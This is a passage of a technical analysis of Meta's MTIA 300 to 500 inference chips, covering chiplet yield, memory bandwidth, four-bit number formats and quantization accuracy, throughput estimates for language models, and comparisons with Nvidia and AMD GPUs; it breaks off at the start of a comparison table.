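This is encouraging evidence that the silicon works as designed, but it gives little indication of the chip's speed because Meta has not published the simulations. A chip can match its simulation exactly and still reach only a third of its peak performance on real models.

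In *Meta自研AI芯片明年上半年部署，旨在降低成本，减少对英伟达依赖*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 杨 reports that Yee Jiun Song, a Meta vice-president of engineering, said the tests had found no obvious design flaws but months of debugging and tuning remained. Song also described the chips as general inference hardware built around HBM, not as competitors for services that need extremely fast responses.

### Four smaller compute chiplets in MTIA 500

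In mid-September 2026, Meta was about a month from finishing the design of MTIA 500, so the chip's specifications are targets. The package has four compute chiplets in a 2×2 square, surrounded by HBM stacks. Two network chiplets provide the scale-up links, and an SoC chiplet connects over PCIe to the host CPU and the scale-out network cards.

The compute chiplets are smaller than those in earlier generations, which makes each one more likely to come out of the factory without a defect. If defects fall randomly on a wafer, a simple formula gives the share of good dies, or yield:

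yield = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

Meta has not published the sizes of these dies or their defect rates. As an illustration, take 800 mm² of compute silicon and 0.1 defects per cm²:

| Compute silicon in a package | Yield per die | Silicon manufactured per working package |
|---|---|---|
| One die of 800 mm² | 45% | 1,780 mm² |
| Two dies of 400 mm² | 67% | 1,190 mm² |
| Four dies of 200 mm² | 82% | 980 mm² |

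The chance that four randomly chosen small dies are all good is 0.82⁴, or 45%, the same as for the large die. But because the manufacturer tests the small dies before assembly, it can throw away only the faulty 200 mm² pieces and combine good ones from anywhere on the wafer. Each working package therefore uses 45% less silicon than one with a single large die.

Meta's actual saving is probably smaller, because spare rows of processing elements already make many defective chiplets usable. If spare rows could repair every defect in 70% of the area, the yields would be 79% for the large die and 94% for the small ones, and the saving would fall to about 16%. Each small chiplet also needs its own spare row.

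Assembly adds another risk, because a compute chiplet that fails during bonding can ruin the whole package, including its expensive HBM. If 1% of compute chiplets failed this way, the manufacturer would lose about 4% of packages with four compute chiplets and 2% of those with two.

Splitting the silicon into more compute chiplets also increases traffic between dies. If the chip spreads its data evenly across all its HBM, each of two compute chiplets reads half its data from its own memory and half from the other chiplet's. With four, each reads only a quarter from its own memory. At MTIA 500's full bandwidth of 27.6 TB/s, traffic between compute chiplets is 20.7 TB/s with four chiplets, up from 13.8 TB/s with two.

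A third of that traffic goes to the diagonally opposite chiplet. If the chiplets connect only along their shared edges, this data has to cross two boundaries, and the total load on the links is 27.6 TB/s, twice that of a two-chiplet design. Each crossing uses some energy and adds some delay.

Software can avoid much of this by storing data beside the chiplet that will use it. The earlier mixture-of-experts example put four experts on each chip, so MTIA 500 could give each compute chiplet its own expert. The weights would then stay in the nearest HBM, and only the tokens' data would move. However, a heavily used expert would have only a quarter of the chip's compute and bandwidth, while the other three chiplets might be mostly idle.

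### More capacity, and domains beyond 72 chips

MTIA 500 has 50% more memory bandwidth than MTIA 450 and 43% more throughput in BF16, MX8 and MX4, so MX4 is still six times as fast as BF16. Meta says the chip also has further hardware acceleration and new data types, but it has not described them.

MTIA 500 has 384 to 512 GB of memory, the first increase in capacity since MTIA 400. This is 33 to 78% more than MTIA 450, and Meta rounds the upper figure to "up to 80%". Meta has not explained why it gives a range. It may plan two versions, or it may not have chosen a supplier's memory part when it published the figures.

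For long conversations, MTIA 500's extra memory capacity may matter more than its extra compute. Llama 3 70B occupies about 37 GB in MX4, and each user with a 128,000-token context needs a 42.9 GB cache. MTIA 450 therefore has room for five such users, while MTIA 500 has room for eight with 384 GB or eleven with 512 GB. In the 512 GB version, capacity grows more than bandwidth, so reading the full memory takes 18.6 milliseconds, compared with 15.7 on MTIA 450. When full, that version would serve more users but generate each user's tokens slightly more slowly.

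Scale-up bandwidth stays at 1.2 TB/s from MTIA 400 to MTIA 500, while MX4 compute rises 2.5-fold and memory bandwidth threefold. The expert exchanges in the MTIA 400 example, which took 0.6 milliseconds per token, would therefore take just as long on MTIA 500 and make up a larger share of the total time.

Accounts of the size of MTIA 500's scale-up domain differ. Meta's March specifications, as The Decoder reproduces them, list 72 chips. After Meta's Hot Chips talk in August, ServeTheHome wrote that MTIA 500 would focus more on scaling, in line with an industry trend towards domains of more than 72 chips, but gave no number. Meta may have changed its plans between March and August, or it may offer a larger domain as an option later.

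In the earlier example, a domain of 144 chips would reduce the number of experts on each chip from four to two. At 64 users per chip, each expert would receive 256 tokens instead of 128, and the chips would do twice as much arithmetic per byte of expert weights. Meta would probably have to extend its fastest network beyond a single rack, which would require longer links and more switches. 杨 reports that Meta's later chips may benefit from optical fibre, which carries fast signals much further than copper.

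## Where the 4.5-fold and 25-fold increases come from

Both of Meta's figures compare MTIA 500 with MTIA 300. The 4.5-fold increase in memory bandwidth is a like-for-like comparison, but the 25-fold increase in compute compares MTIA 500's four-bit rate with MTIA 300's eight-bit rate. In the same number format, peak compute increases about 8.3-fold.

| | MTIA 300 | MTIA 400 | MTIA 450 | MTIA 500 | Change from 300 to 500 |
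|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDP (W) | 800 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,700 | 2.1× |
| HBM capacity (GB) | 216 | 288 | 288 | 384–512 | 1.8–2.4× |
| HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | 6.1 | 9.2 | 18.4 | 27.6 | 4.5× |
| Peak BF16 (PFLOPS) | 0.6 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 | 8.3× |
| Peak MX8 (PFLOPS) | 1.2 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 8.3× |
| Peak MX4 (PFLOPS) | Not supported | 12 | 21 | 30 | – |
| Scale-up domain (chips) | 16 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 4.5× |
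| Scale-up bandwidth per chip (TB/s) | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2× |
| Scale-out bandwidth per chip (GB/s) | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.5× |

The Decoder and Wccftech print Meta's table with identical values, and the percentages in Meta's text match them. SiliconANGLE lists MTIA 500's memory as up to 516 GB, probably a misprint for 512 GB.

The BF16 rates of MTIA 300's 72 processing elements add up to 0.56 PFLOPS, which the table rounds to 0.6, so the increase in BF16 is closer to ninefold. MTIA 500's figures are design targets, so the 4.5-fold and 25-fold increases are partly forecasts.

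### Memory bandwidth: 1.5 × 2 × 1.5

Bandwidth rises by 50% from MTIA 300 to MTIA 400, doubles with MTIA 450, and rises by another 50% with MTIA 500. Together, these steps give a 4.5-fold increase (1.5 × 2 × 1.5).

In the first step, Meta used eight memory stacks instead of six, which accounts for a factor of 1.33, and ran each about 13% faster. MTIA 450 doubled the bandwidth without changing the capacity, which heise online takes as a sign of a new memory generation, possibly HBM4. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections, twice as many as an HBM3E stack, so eight of them would deliver MTIA 450's 18.4 TB/s with each connection running at the same speed as in MTIA 400.

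If MTIA 500 also has eight stacks, each connection has to run 50% faster, at about 13.5 gigabits per second. That layout would explain why Meta gives a capacity range of 384 to 512 GB. With 4 GB memory dies, eight stacks hold 384 GB if each has 12 dies and 512 GB if each has 16. Twelve of MTIA 450's stacks would also supply the right bandwidth, but at 36 GB each they would hold 432 GB, which matches neither end of the range.

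Under either interpretation, much of the 4.5-fold increase comes from better memory that Meta buys from suppliers. Meta contributes by fitting the memory stacks into the package and building compute chiplets that can use them.

### Peak compute: 8.3 × 3

The 25-fold figure is MTIA 500's 30 PFLOPS in MX4 divided by MTIA 300's 1.2 PFLOPS in MX8. Meta notes the change of format in parentheses after the number, but it is easy to miss. The Decoder, for example, writes that computing power "jumps 25x" and gives the formats only in its table. SiliconANGLE gives both chips' rates in the same format, MX8.

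The multiple depends heavily on which formats are compared. Dividing the same 30 PFLOPS by MTIA 300's BF16 rate would give a 50-fold increase.

| Step | HBM bandwidth | Peak MX8 | Peak MX4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 to 400 | 1.5× | 5× | First supported |
| MTIA 400 to 450 | 2× | 1.17× | 1.75× |
| MTIA 450 to 500 | 1.5× | 1.43× | 1.43× |
| All steps | 4.5× | 8.3× | 2.5× |

The remaining factor of three is the ratio of MTIA 500's MX4 rate to its MX8 rate. Halving the numbers from eight bits to four doubles the rate, and the additional four-bit throughput that Meta introduced with MTIA 450 multiplies it by another 1.5.

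Most of the same-format gain came with MTIA 400, which has five times the MX8 compute of MTIA 300. The two later chips together add another 67%. MTIA 300, a chip for recommendation training, is also a low starting point. MTIA 400 was the first of the four that Meta adapted to generative AI, and from it to MTIA 500, bandwidth triples and MX4 compute rises 2.5-fold. These smaller multiples describe Meta's progress on inference chips better than the 4.5-fold and 25-fold increases do.

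### Gains per watt

MTIA 500's TDP is 2.1 times MTIA 300's, so Meta can run fewer than half as many MTIA 500s on the same supply of electricity. One megawatt can power 1,250 MTIA 300s or 588 MTIA 500s, counting only the accelerator modules.

| Per watt of TDP | MTIA 300 | MTIA 400 | MTIA 450 | MTIA 500 | Change from 300 to 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM bandwidth | 7.6 GB/s | 7.7 GB/s | 13.1 GB/s | 16.2 GB/s | 2.1× |
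| Peak MX8 | 1.5 TFLOPS | 5 TFLOPS | 5 TFLOPS | 5.9 TFLOPS | 3.9× |
| Peak MX4 | – | 10 TFLOPS | 15 TFLOPS | 17.6 TFLOPS | – |

The 25-fold figure, which compares MX4 with MX8, becomes about 12-fold per watt.

MTIA 400 has barely more bandwidth per watt than MTIA 300, because power rose almost as fast as bandwidth. Its MX8 compute per watt more than tripled, partly because MTIA 300 has few arithmetic units relative to the power its memory and network consume. From MTIA 400 to MTIA 500, bandwidth per watt doubles, while MX8 compute per watt rises only 18%.

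Memory-bound work leaves many arithmetic units idle, so a chip may draw much less power than its TDP. These ratios also exclude host CPUs, switches and cooling equipment.

### Network bandwidth and memory capacity

Scale-up bandwidth per chip rises from 1 TB/s on MTIA 300 to 1.2 TB/s on MTIA 400, and this small gain comes from reassigning existing links. Meta reserves 200 GB/s of MTIA 300's 1.2 TB/s for traffic between racks, while MTIA 400 uses its full 1.2 TB/s inside the rack. Compared with the 800 GB/s of MTIA 300's initial wiring, the increase is 1.5-fold, still far below the growth in compute.

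The larger scale-up domain makes up for some of this. A domain of 72 MTIA 500s has about 20 times the memory bandwidth, 37 times the MX8 compute and 8 to 11 times the memory of 16 MTIA 300s. However, a factor of 4.5 in each figure comes from using more chips.

Memory capacity per chip rises 1.8 to 2.4-fold from MTIA 300 to MTIA 500, and the number of weights that fit rises further if each weight is stored in fewer bits. With memory used only for weights, MTIA 300 can hold about 210 billion in MX8, and MTIA 500 can hold 720 to 960 billion in MX4, which is 3.5 to 4.6 times as many. The same change of format and chip raises the number of weights that can be read per second 8.8-fold.

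### Whether to count the change of format

The 25-fold comparison is reasonable for a model that works well with four-bit numbers. MTIA 300 has no MX4 arithmetic, so it would have to expand the numbers to eight bits and could not exceed 1.2 PFLOPS. MTIA 500 could run the same multiplications at up to 30 PFLOPS. Meta also had to devote silicon to the four-bit circuits, so their speed is as much a result of the chip's design as its speed in other formats.

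A model that needs eight bits does not get the extra factor of three, so its peak gain is 8.3-fold. Many models use four-bit weights with eight-bit activations, and this mix may run no faster than the MX8 rate.

Weights are easier to shorten than activations because engineers know them before deployment and can spend hours choosing how to round them, whereas activations change with every prompt. *Cruella* (2026), a design for an arithmetic unit on reprogrammable chips, includes tests of both. With feed-forward weights in MXFP4 and attention in BF16, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B stayed within 1.1 percentage points of the original models' accuracy at context lengths from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. With attention in MXFP4, the models lost a large part of their accuracy. Eight-bit attention, with the same four-bit weights, lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points compared with BF16 attention.

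Some developers avoid converting the weights afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, for example, comes with MXFP4 weights and has no BF16 release.

### Measurements of four-bit accuracy

Eight-bit inference is the natural baseline, and it reduces quality only slightly. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a group of open language models, a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 89.6% in FP8 and 89.5% in BF16. The largest model, with 375 billion parameters, stayed within 0.7 points on every benchmark, and a 7-billion-parameter model lost 1.2 points. These results support using the 8.3-fold figure without much allowance for lost quality, although the tests used short contexts and so provide little evidence about very long conversations.

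At four bits, a model's score depends heavily on the conversion method. *TORQ* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B averaged 74.8% in BF16 but only 38.4% with simple rounding to the nearest MXFP4 value. The paper's own method raised the score to 73.6%. It rotates the activations, mixing neighbouring numbers so that an unusually large one spreads across its block. In a block of four, a rotation can turn 8, 0, 0, 0 into 4, 4, 4, 4, which allows a smaller shared scale. Rotating the weights to match leaves the result of the multiplication unchanged apart from rounding.

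Even then, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) was 11% higher than in BF16, a wider gap than the benchmark scores suggest.

*MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (Frumkin, Khodamoradi et al., 2026) tested many combinations of methods on six models with one to eight billion parameters. The conversion method affected accuracy as much as the choice between MXFP4 and NVFP4, Nvidia's four-bit format. Rotation helped MXFP4 considerably but on average did not help NVFP4, whose smaller blocks and more precise scales already handle large numbers better. Both formats reached competitive accuracy when converted with a method that suited them.

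Meta's own researchers studied the same gap in *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026). Standard MXFP4 trailed NVFP4 by about 10% in accuracy, and they reduced this to under 1% on average with blocks of 16 numbers and two changes to the scaling:

- Overflow-aware scaling changes when the shared scale doubles. Under the standard rule, the largest number in a block can end up at 7.6, which MX4 cuts to 6, an error of 21%. Doubling the scale turns it into 3.8, which rounds to 4, an error of about 5%. The new rule doubles the scale whenever the largest number would exceed 7.
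- Macro block scaling gives each group of 128 numbers an additional factor between 1 and 2. This recovers some of the precision that the power-of-two scales lose.

Frumkin and colleagues also propose moving the limit to 7, and this improved on the standard rule in 67% of their four-bit configurations.

Meta's two scaling methods make matrix multiplication take 6.2% longer. If MTIA 500 slowed by the same amount, its effective MX4 peak would fall to about 28 PFLOPS, 23.5 times MTIA 300's MX8 rate. The tests ran on Nvidia hardware, which already supports blocks of 16, so a chip limited to the standard blocks of 32 would get only part of the improvement.

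The paper also suggests why Meta might want its own data types. In its model of a matrix engine, halving the block size to 16 adds only 2% to the area, while Nvidia's more precise scale format adds another 12.6%. Meta says MTIA 450's custom formats have minimal impact on chip area, which would fit smaller blocks with power-of-two scales, but it has not confirmed that it chose them.

Four-bit formats reduce accuracy more on reasoning tasks, perhaps because an early mistake can spoil every later step. *M2XFP* (2026), which proposes a modified four-bit format, found that MXFP4 reduced the accuracy of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, by 12%. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), an NVFP4 version of Llama-3.1-8B lost 3.8 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only 1.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. That comparison covers one pair of models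 and 200 questions per test, but it suggests that a good score on a knowledge test is not enough to justify four-bit arithmetic for mathematics or code.

Mixing formats is safer. Frumkin and colleagues combined six-bit activations with four-bit weights and matched or exceeded their BF16 baseline on Llama-3.1-8B. Eight-bit activations would be more precise still, but the four-bit weights might then only save memory, without speeding up the arithmetic.

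A rough calculation shows the range for Llama 3 70B, whose feed-forward networks hold about 80% of the weights. Suppose those networks run entirely in MX4 and everything else in MX8, and ignore the arithmetic on attention scores. MTIA 500's average peak is then

1 ÷ (0.8/30 + 0.2/10) = 21.4 PFLOPS,

or 18 times MTIA 300's MX8 rate. If the feed-forward activations also need eight bits and mixed arithmetic is no faster than MX8, the gain falls back to 8.3-fold.

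## What each generation gains in inference and in training

Meta prioritized recommendation training with MTIA 300, general use with MTIA 400, and generative AI inference with MTIA 450 and 500, so how much a newer chip improves performance depends on the workload. In the language-model examples below, MTIA 500 is about 2 to 25 times as fast as MTIA 300.

### The inference-first argument

Meta argues that mainstream GPUs are built for large-scale pre-training of generative models, the most demanding job, and that companies then use them for inference, often less economically. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. It consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, so a chip built for it needs many arithmetic units. During decode, most of those units are idle while data arrives from memory, though the buyer has paid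 for them. Meta designs MTIA 450 and 500 for inference first and for other work as needed.

Training on an inference chip is also wasteful, because it leaves expensive memory bandwidth idle. Designing for inference first therefore suits a company that runs much more inference than training. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's new MTIA lineup joins hyperscalers' unified push for dedicated inferencing chips* describes a similar split at Google, Amazon and Microsoft, with custom chips taking over high-volume, predictable inference while GPUs keep large-scale pre-training. The four companies' similar choices suggest that they all expect savings, but don't show how large those savings are.

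杨 reports that in September 2026 Meta vice-president Yee Jiun Song said paying about 30% more for a chip that handles both training and inference would be completely unacceptable at a scale of several gigawatts. At that premium, the same budget buys 23% fewer chips. The flexible chip would be worth its price only if Meta could manage with 23% fewer, for instance by moving chips between training and inference as demand changed.

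Song was explaining why Meta had cancelled Olympus, a chip for both training and inference that it had planned for 2028 or 2029. Cost was probably not the only reason. The research firm SemiAnalysis writes that the system and package design was too aggressive and the software was far from ready. According to Sherwood News, reports came out weeks before the March announcement that Meta had scrapped Olympus after design problems. Meta may therefore have chosen its inference-first strategy partly because a training chip is hard to build, as well as for economic reasons.

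### Operations per byte

The corner of each chip's roofline, its peak compute divided by its memory bandwidth, shows how the balance between the two has shifted.

| Peak operations per byte | MTIA 300 | MTIA 400 | MTIA 450 | MTIA 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 92 | 326 | 190 | 181 |
| MX8 | 196 | 652 | 380 | 362 |
| MX4 | – | 1,300 | 1,140 | 1,090 |

Compute grew faster than bandwidth up to MTIA 400 and more slowly after it. From MTIA 400 to MTIA 450, the ratio of compute to bandwidth fell by 42% in MX8. It fell by only 12% in MX4 because Meta also increased four-bit compute when it doubled the bandwidth.

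Even MTIA 500 has far more arithmetic capacity than it needs to decode for a single user. Each MX4 weight takes up 0.53 bytes and needs two operations, or about four operations per byte, so more than 99% of the chip's four-bit capacity would sit idle. The extra capacity is for processing prompts and serving many users at once.

### Decode for one user

A dense language model uses all its weights for every token, so a chip running one with 70 billion parameters for a single user reads each weight from memory once per token. The shortest possible time per token is the size of the weights divided by the chip's memory bandwidth, taken here from the specifications that Wccftech reproduces.

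| | MTIA 300 | MTIA 400 | MTIA 450 | MTIA 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | MX8 | MX4 | MX4 | MX4 |
| Data read per token | 72.2 GB | 37.2 GB | 37.2 GB | 37.2 GB |
| Shortest time per token | 11.8 ms | 4.0 ms | 2.0 ms | 1.35 ms |
| Tokens per second | 85 | 247 | 495 | 742 |

MTIA 500 is nearly nine times as fast as MTIA 300 because its bandwidth is 4.51 times as high and its shorter format fits 1.94 times as many weights into each byte (4.51 × 1.94 = 8.75).

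MTIA 300 might get some of that gain too. It has no four-bit arithmetic, but it could store the weights in MX4 and expand them to eight bits in software. At 6.12 TB/s it would read about 11.5 trillion weights per second, and its 35 TFLOPS of non-matrix arithmetic would allow three operations per weight. If programmers could fit the conversion into three operations, MTIA 300 would need 6.1 milliseconds per token and MTIA 500's lead would shrink to 4.5-fold.

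The lead also shrinks if an operator splits the model across chips to make it respond faster. On eight chips, reading the weights takes 1.5 milliseconds on MTIA 300 and 0.17 on MTIA 500. Each token also requires 160 AllReduces, which add almost a millisecond on both chips if each takes the 6 microseconds that Bland and colleagues measured on MTIA 300. The totals are 2.4 and 1.1 milliseconds, so MTIA 500 is only 2.2 times as fast. Unless Meta has shortened the network delay since MTIA 300, its later chips will get little benefit from their extra bandwidth in this arrangement.

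### Batches and stored context

Operators rarely give a whole chip to one user. In a batch, the arithmetic on the weights takes as long as reading them when

users = peak operations per byte × bytes per weight ÷ 2

because each user needs two operations per weight. For MTIA 450 in MX4, this gives 1,141 × 0.531 ÷ 2, or 303 users. The same formula gives 101 for MTIA 300 in MX8, 346 for MTIA 400 and 289 for MTIA 500.

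With batches that large, MTIA 500 could in theory produce 214,000 tokens per second and MTIA 300 about 8,600, which is the full 25-fold increase. However, this calculation ignores the users' key-value caches. In a model shaped like Llama 3 70B, with the cache stored as 16-bit numbers, each user's cache takes up 2.7 GB at a context of 8,192 tokens. The next table assumes that each chip serves as many such users as its memory can hold. The ranges for MTIA 500 cover its two possible memory sizes.

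| | MTIA 300 | MTIA 400 | MTIA 450 | MTIA 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users needed to reach the arithmetic limit, without caches | 101 | 346 | 303 | 289 |
| Users whose caches fit | 53 | 93 | 93 | 129–176 |
| Time per token for each user | 35 ms | 31 ms | 16 ms | 14–18 ms |
| Tokens per second for all users | 1,500 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 9,300–9,500 |

Every chip runs out of memory before it has enough users to keep its arithmetic units busy. With memory full, MTIA 500 produces about six times as many tokens as MTIA 300. The gain is smaller than for a single user because each user's cache takes up the same number of bytes on every chip, whatever the format of the weights. It still exceeds the 4.5-fold increase in memory bandwidth because the weights fill a third of MTIA 300's memory and at most a tenth of MTIA 500's, which leaves MTIA 500 a larger share of its bandwidth for reading caches. Longer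 contexts reduce the number of users by about the same proportion on every chip, so the gain hardly changes.

Pooling the memory of several chips would make room for more users but would not make decode compute-bound for this model. For each token, MTIA 450 needs 146 microseconds to read one user's cache and only 7 microseconds for that user's multiplications with the weights. The two times would be equal at a context of about 375 tokens, and at longer contexts the chip's extra MX4 throughput does not speed up decode. An eight-bit cache would raise this threshold to about 750 tokens, and models that compress their caches more heavily would raise it further.

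All these figures are upper bounds on speed. They assume programs use the full memory bandwidth, and they leave out scheduling, softmax and the space taken up by intermediate results. A mixture-of-experts model would behave differently, because it reads only some of its weights for each token when there are few users and has to exchange data between chips.

### Prefill and the cost of a whole request

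Prefill depends mainly on peak compute. A prompt of 8,192 tokens needs 2 × 70 billion × 8,192 operations, or about 1.15 × 10^15, for the multiplications with the weights. At peak speed, each chip would take this long:

| | MTIA 300 | MTIA 400 | MTIA 450 | MTIA 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MX8 | 956 ms | 191 ms | 164 ms | 115 ms |
| MX4 | – | 96 ms | 55 ms | 38 ms |

Computing attention scores would add roughly 8% to the operations at this length and more than double the total at 128,000 tokens, so Meta's attention hardware matters most for long prompts.

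The biggest step for prefill is MTIA 400, whereas for decode MTIA 450 matters more.

Decode looks much slower than prefill to the person waiting, but the chip shares each decode step among many users. If a user sends that 8,192-token prompt and receives 500 tokens, MTIA 450 spends 55 to 164 milliseconds on the prompt. With the chip's memory full, the answer takes almost eight seconds to appear, yet this user's share of the chip's time is only about 84 milliseconds. Adding the two phases gives the chip time that one request uses up:

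| Chip time per request | MTIA 300 | MTIA 400 | MTIA 450 | MTIA 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill in MX8 | 1.29 s | 0.36 s | 0.25 s | 0.17 s |
| Prefill in MX4 | – | 0.26 s | 0.14 s | 0.09 s |

On this estimate, an MTIA 500 handles 7.6 times as many requests as an MTIA 300 if prefill runs in eight bits and 14 times as many if it runs in four. From MTIA 400 to MTIA 450, the gain is 1.4-fold with eight-bit prefill and 1.9-fold with four-bit. Longer answers would bring these numbers closer to the decode figures, and longer prompts would bring them closer to the prefill figures. If the chips reach a smaller share of their peak compute than of their memory bandwidth, prefill will affect the gains more than this estimate assumes.

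Operators can also run the two phases on different chips, which is called disaggregation. Meta's MTIA plugin for vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, supports this. Meta could process prompts on MTIA 400 and generate answers on MTIA 450, whose extra bandwidth would contribute little during prefill. The MTIA 400 would have to send each user's cache to the MTIA 450. Sending 2.7 GB between racks at 100 GB/s takes 27 milliseconds, and the transfer can begin before prefill has finished. Meta has not announced plans to combine its chips like this.

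### Recommendation training on the later chips

Meta says MTIA 450 and 500 can also train recommendation models. Both chips have half the scale-out bandwidth of MTIA 300, but a job that needed many racks of MTIA 300 might fit into one rack of MTIA 500.

| | 256 MTIA 300s | 72 MTIA 500s |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-up domains | 16 | 1 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,570 TB/s | 1,990 TB/s |
| Peak BF16 | 144 PFLOPS | 360 PFLOPS |
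| Limit on AllToAll traffic, all chips together | 55 TB/s | 86 TB/s |
| Memory | 55 TB | 28–37 TB |
| TDP of the accelerators | 205 kW | 122 kW |

The single MTIA 500 rack beats 256 MTIA 300s in everything except memory. Meta could therefore use it for any job whose tables and training data fit in about half to two-thirds of the memory of those 256 chips. Whether it would be cheaper depends on chip prices and on whether MTIA 500 keeps features such as MTIA 300's sorting hardware, which Meta has not said.

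### What training a generative model requires

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Small rounding errors can build up over millions of weight updates, so developers usually train in BF16 or in carefully managed eight-bit formats. MTIA 450's large gain in MX4 is therefore of little use for training.

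In BF16, MTIA 400 and MTIA 450 both deliver 2.5 TFLOPS per watt of TDP, and MTIA 500 delivers 2.9. With a fixed supply of electricity, Meta could not train faster on MTIA 450 than on MTIA 400, because training reuses each weight for thousands of tokens and benefits little from MTIA 450's doubled bandwidth. MTIA 400 also has the eight-bit format with square blocks that ServeTheHome says is meant for training. It is not known whether the two later chips have it.

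Training needs much more memory per parameter than inference does. In a common set-up with the Adam optimizer, each parameter takes up 16 bytes:

- 2 bytes for the weight in BF16 and 2 for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for two running averages of past gradients

A 70-billion-parameter model then needs 1.12 TB, 30 times as much as its MX4 weights alone. That would fill four MTIA 450s or three MTIA 500s with 384 GB each, before counting the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. But a rack of 72 MTIA 450s has 20.7 TB, enough for the weights and optimizer records of 1.3 trillion parameters, so memory capacity is unlikely to prevent training on these chips.

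The network between racks is a more serious constraint. Each chip has half the bandwidth of an MTIA 300, but more chips share the traffic. Suppose every rack trains a full copy of the 70-billion-parameter model on its own examples, and each chip handles an equal share of the gradients. The gradients take up 140 GB in BF16, so each of a rack's 72 chips handles 1.9 GB. A ring AllReduce across many racks sends almost twice that amount per chip, which takes 39 milliseconds at 100 GB/s. With 16 MTIA 300 chips sharing the work at 200 GB/s each, the same exchange would take 87 milliseconds.

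The 39-millisecond exchange matters more in a larger cluster. If the whole system processes 16 million tokens between weight updates, 100 racks of MTIA 500 running at 40% of their BF16 peak would need about 470 milliseconds for the arithmetic, and the exchange could easily finish during that time. With 1,000 racks and the same number of tokens, the arithmetic would take 47 milliseconds. The exchange would take nearly as long, and any delay would leave chips idle.

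Meta already trains on GPUs with similar network limits. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani et al., 2026) describes the Ohio supercluster on which Meta trained its Muse models. One of the cluster's two platforms, built on Nvidia's GB200, has 72 GPUs in a scale-up domain and two 400-gigabit network cards per GPU. These cards give each GPU 100 GB/s of scale-out bandwidth, the same as MTIA 400, 450 and 500.

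Large training runs also depend on reliability, because a fault in one machine can stop the whole job. During the training of Muse Wonder, Meta's newest frontier models, Lee and colleagues recorded an average of one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 28 minutes. Later fixes raised the average to more than 54,000 GPU-hours between interruptions. An inference service can send users to another rack when one fails, so a chip can be good enough for inference long before it is stable enough for pre-training. Meta has not released comparable figures for MTIA 400 or its successors.

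### Evidence that MTIA has trained generative models

Judging by their specifications, the later chips could train a language model, so Meta's statement that they can be used for this is credible as a claim about the hardware. Meta is more cautious at the end of the same post, where it expects the four generations to "lay the groundwork for future GenAI training".

Meta has not announced any generative model trained on MTIA chips, and its disclosures about its largest models suggest that it trains them on GPUs. The two platforms that Lee and colleagues list in Prometheus use Nvidia GPUs, as will a third that is due soon. Song, who speaks for Meta's chip programme, co-wrote the article.

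Meta's longer-term plans for training chips are unclear. Bloomberg's *Meta Plans to Develop Custom Chips to Train Its AI Models* (2026) reports that the chief financial officer, Susan Li, said on 4 March that processors for training future models were still part of the plan, a week before Meta announced the four chips. By September, Song was describing a programme focused on inference, with Olympus cancelled.

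Meta could use MTIA in training sooner through reinforcement learning. In this later stage of training, a model generates many answers and is updated to reinforce whatever led to the better ones. Generating the answers is ordinary inference, mostly decode, so MTIA 450 or 500 could do it while GPUs update the weights. Meta used reinforcement learning for Muse Wonder but has not said that it plans to divide the work this way.

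## Comparison with Nvidia and AMD accelerators

In the *MTIA-3* paper, Meta compares MTIA 300 with Nvidia's H100 and H200, MTIA 400 with the GB300, and MTIA 450 and 500 with GPUs that had not yet been released. By its specifications, MTIA 400 roughly matches the GB300. MTIA 450 had a large lead in memory bandwidth when Meta announced it, but newer GPUs from Nvidia and AMD have since passed it. These GPUs also have far more eight-bit compute than any MTIA chip.

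### MTIA 300 and the GPUs that do the same job

The H200 is an H100 with larger, faster memory. Wccftech lists the H200 with 141 GB of memory and 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth, and both chips with 2 PFLOPS of dense FP8 compute and power draw of up to 700 W. MTIA 300 has 28% more memory bandwidth than the H200, a much smaller lead than it has over the H100, and 60% of the H200's eight-bit compute.

Meta now has newer GPUs for training recommendation models. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta and AMD engineers moved this training to AMD's MI350X, with Nvidia's B200 as the baseline.

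| | MTIA 300 | B200 | MI350X |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM capacity | 216 GB | 180 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 6.12 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Peak BF16, dense | 0.56 PFLOPS | 2.25 PFLOPS | 2.3 PFLOPS |
| Scale-up bandwidth, one-way | 0.8 to 1 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 0.54 TB/s |
| Power (for the GPUs, Meta's own limit) | 800 W | 750 W | 1,000 W |

Both GPUs have 31% more memory bandwidth than MTIA 300 and four times the BF16 compute. Meta has claimed training parity only with older GPUs, so on most models a B200 should be faster than an MTIA 300. The case for MTIA 300 then depends on its price and its fast links between racks.

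### MTIA 400, 450 and 500 beside current GPUs

Some of Nvidia's and AMD's figures need converting before they can be listed alongside Meta's. Nvidia advertises 50 PFLOPS of four-bit inference for Rubin, the successor to its Blackwell generation, but labels this figure sparse. Sparse figures count multiplications that the hardware skips because a number is zero, and a model benefits only if its zeros fall in a pattern the chip supports. Rubin's dense figure is 35 PFLOPS. Nvidia and AMD also state scale-up bandwidth as the sum of both directions, so the table lists half the stated amount. Meta gives no separate sparse figures, and the table lists its peak figures as dense.

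| | MTIA 400 | MTIA 450 | MTIA 500 | Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | Nvidia Rubin | AMD MI455X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
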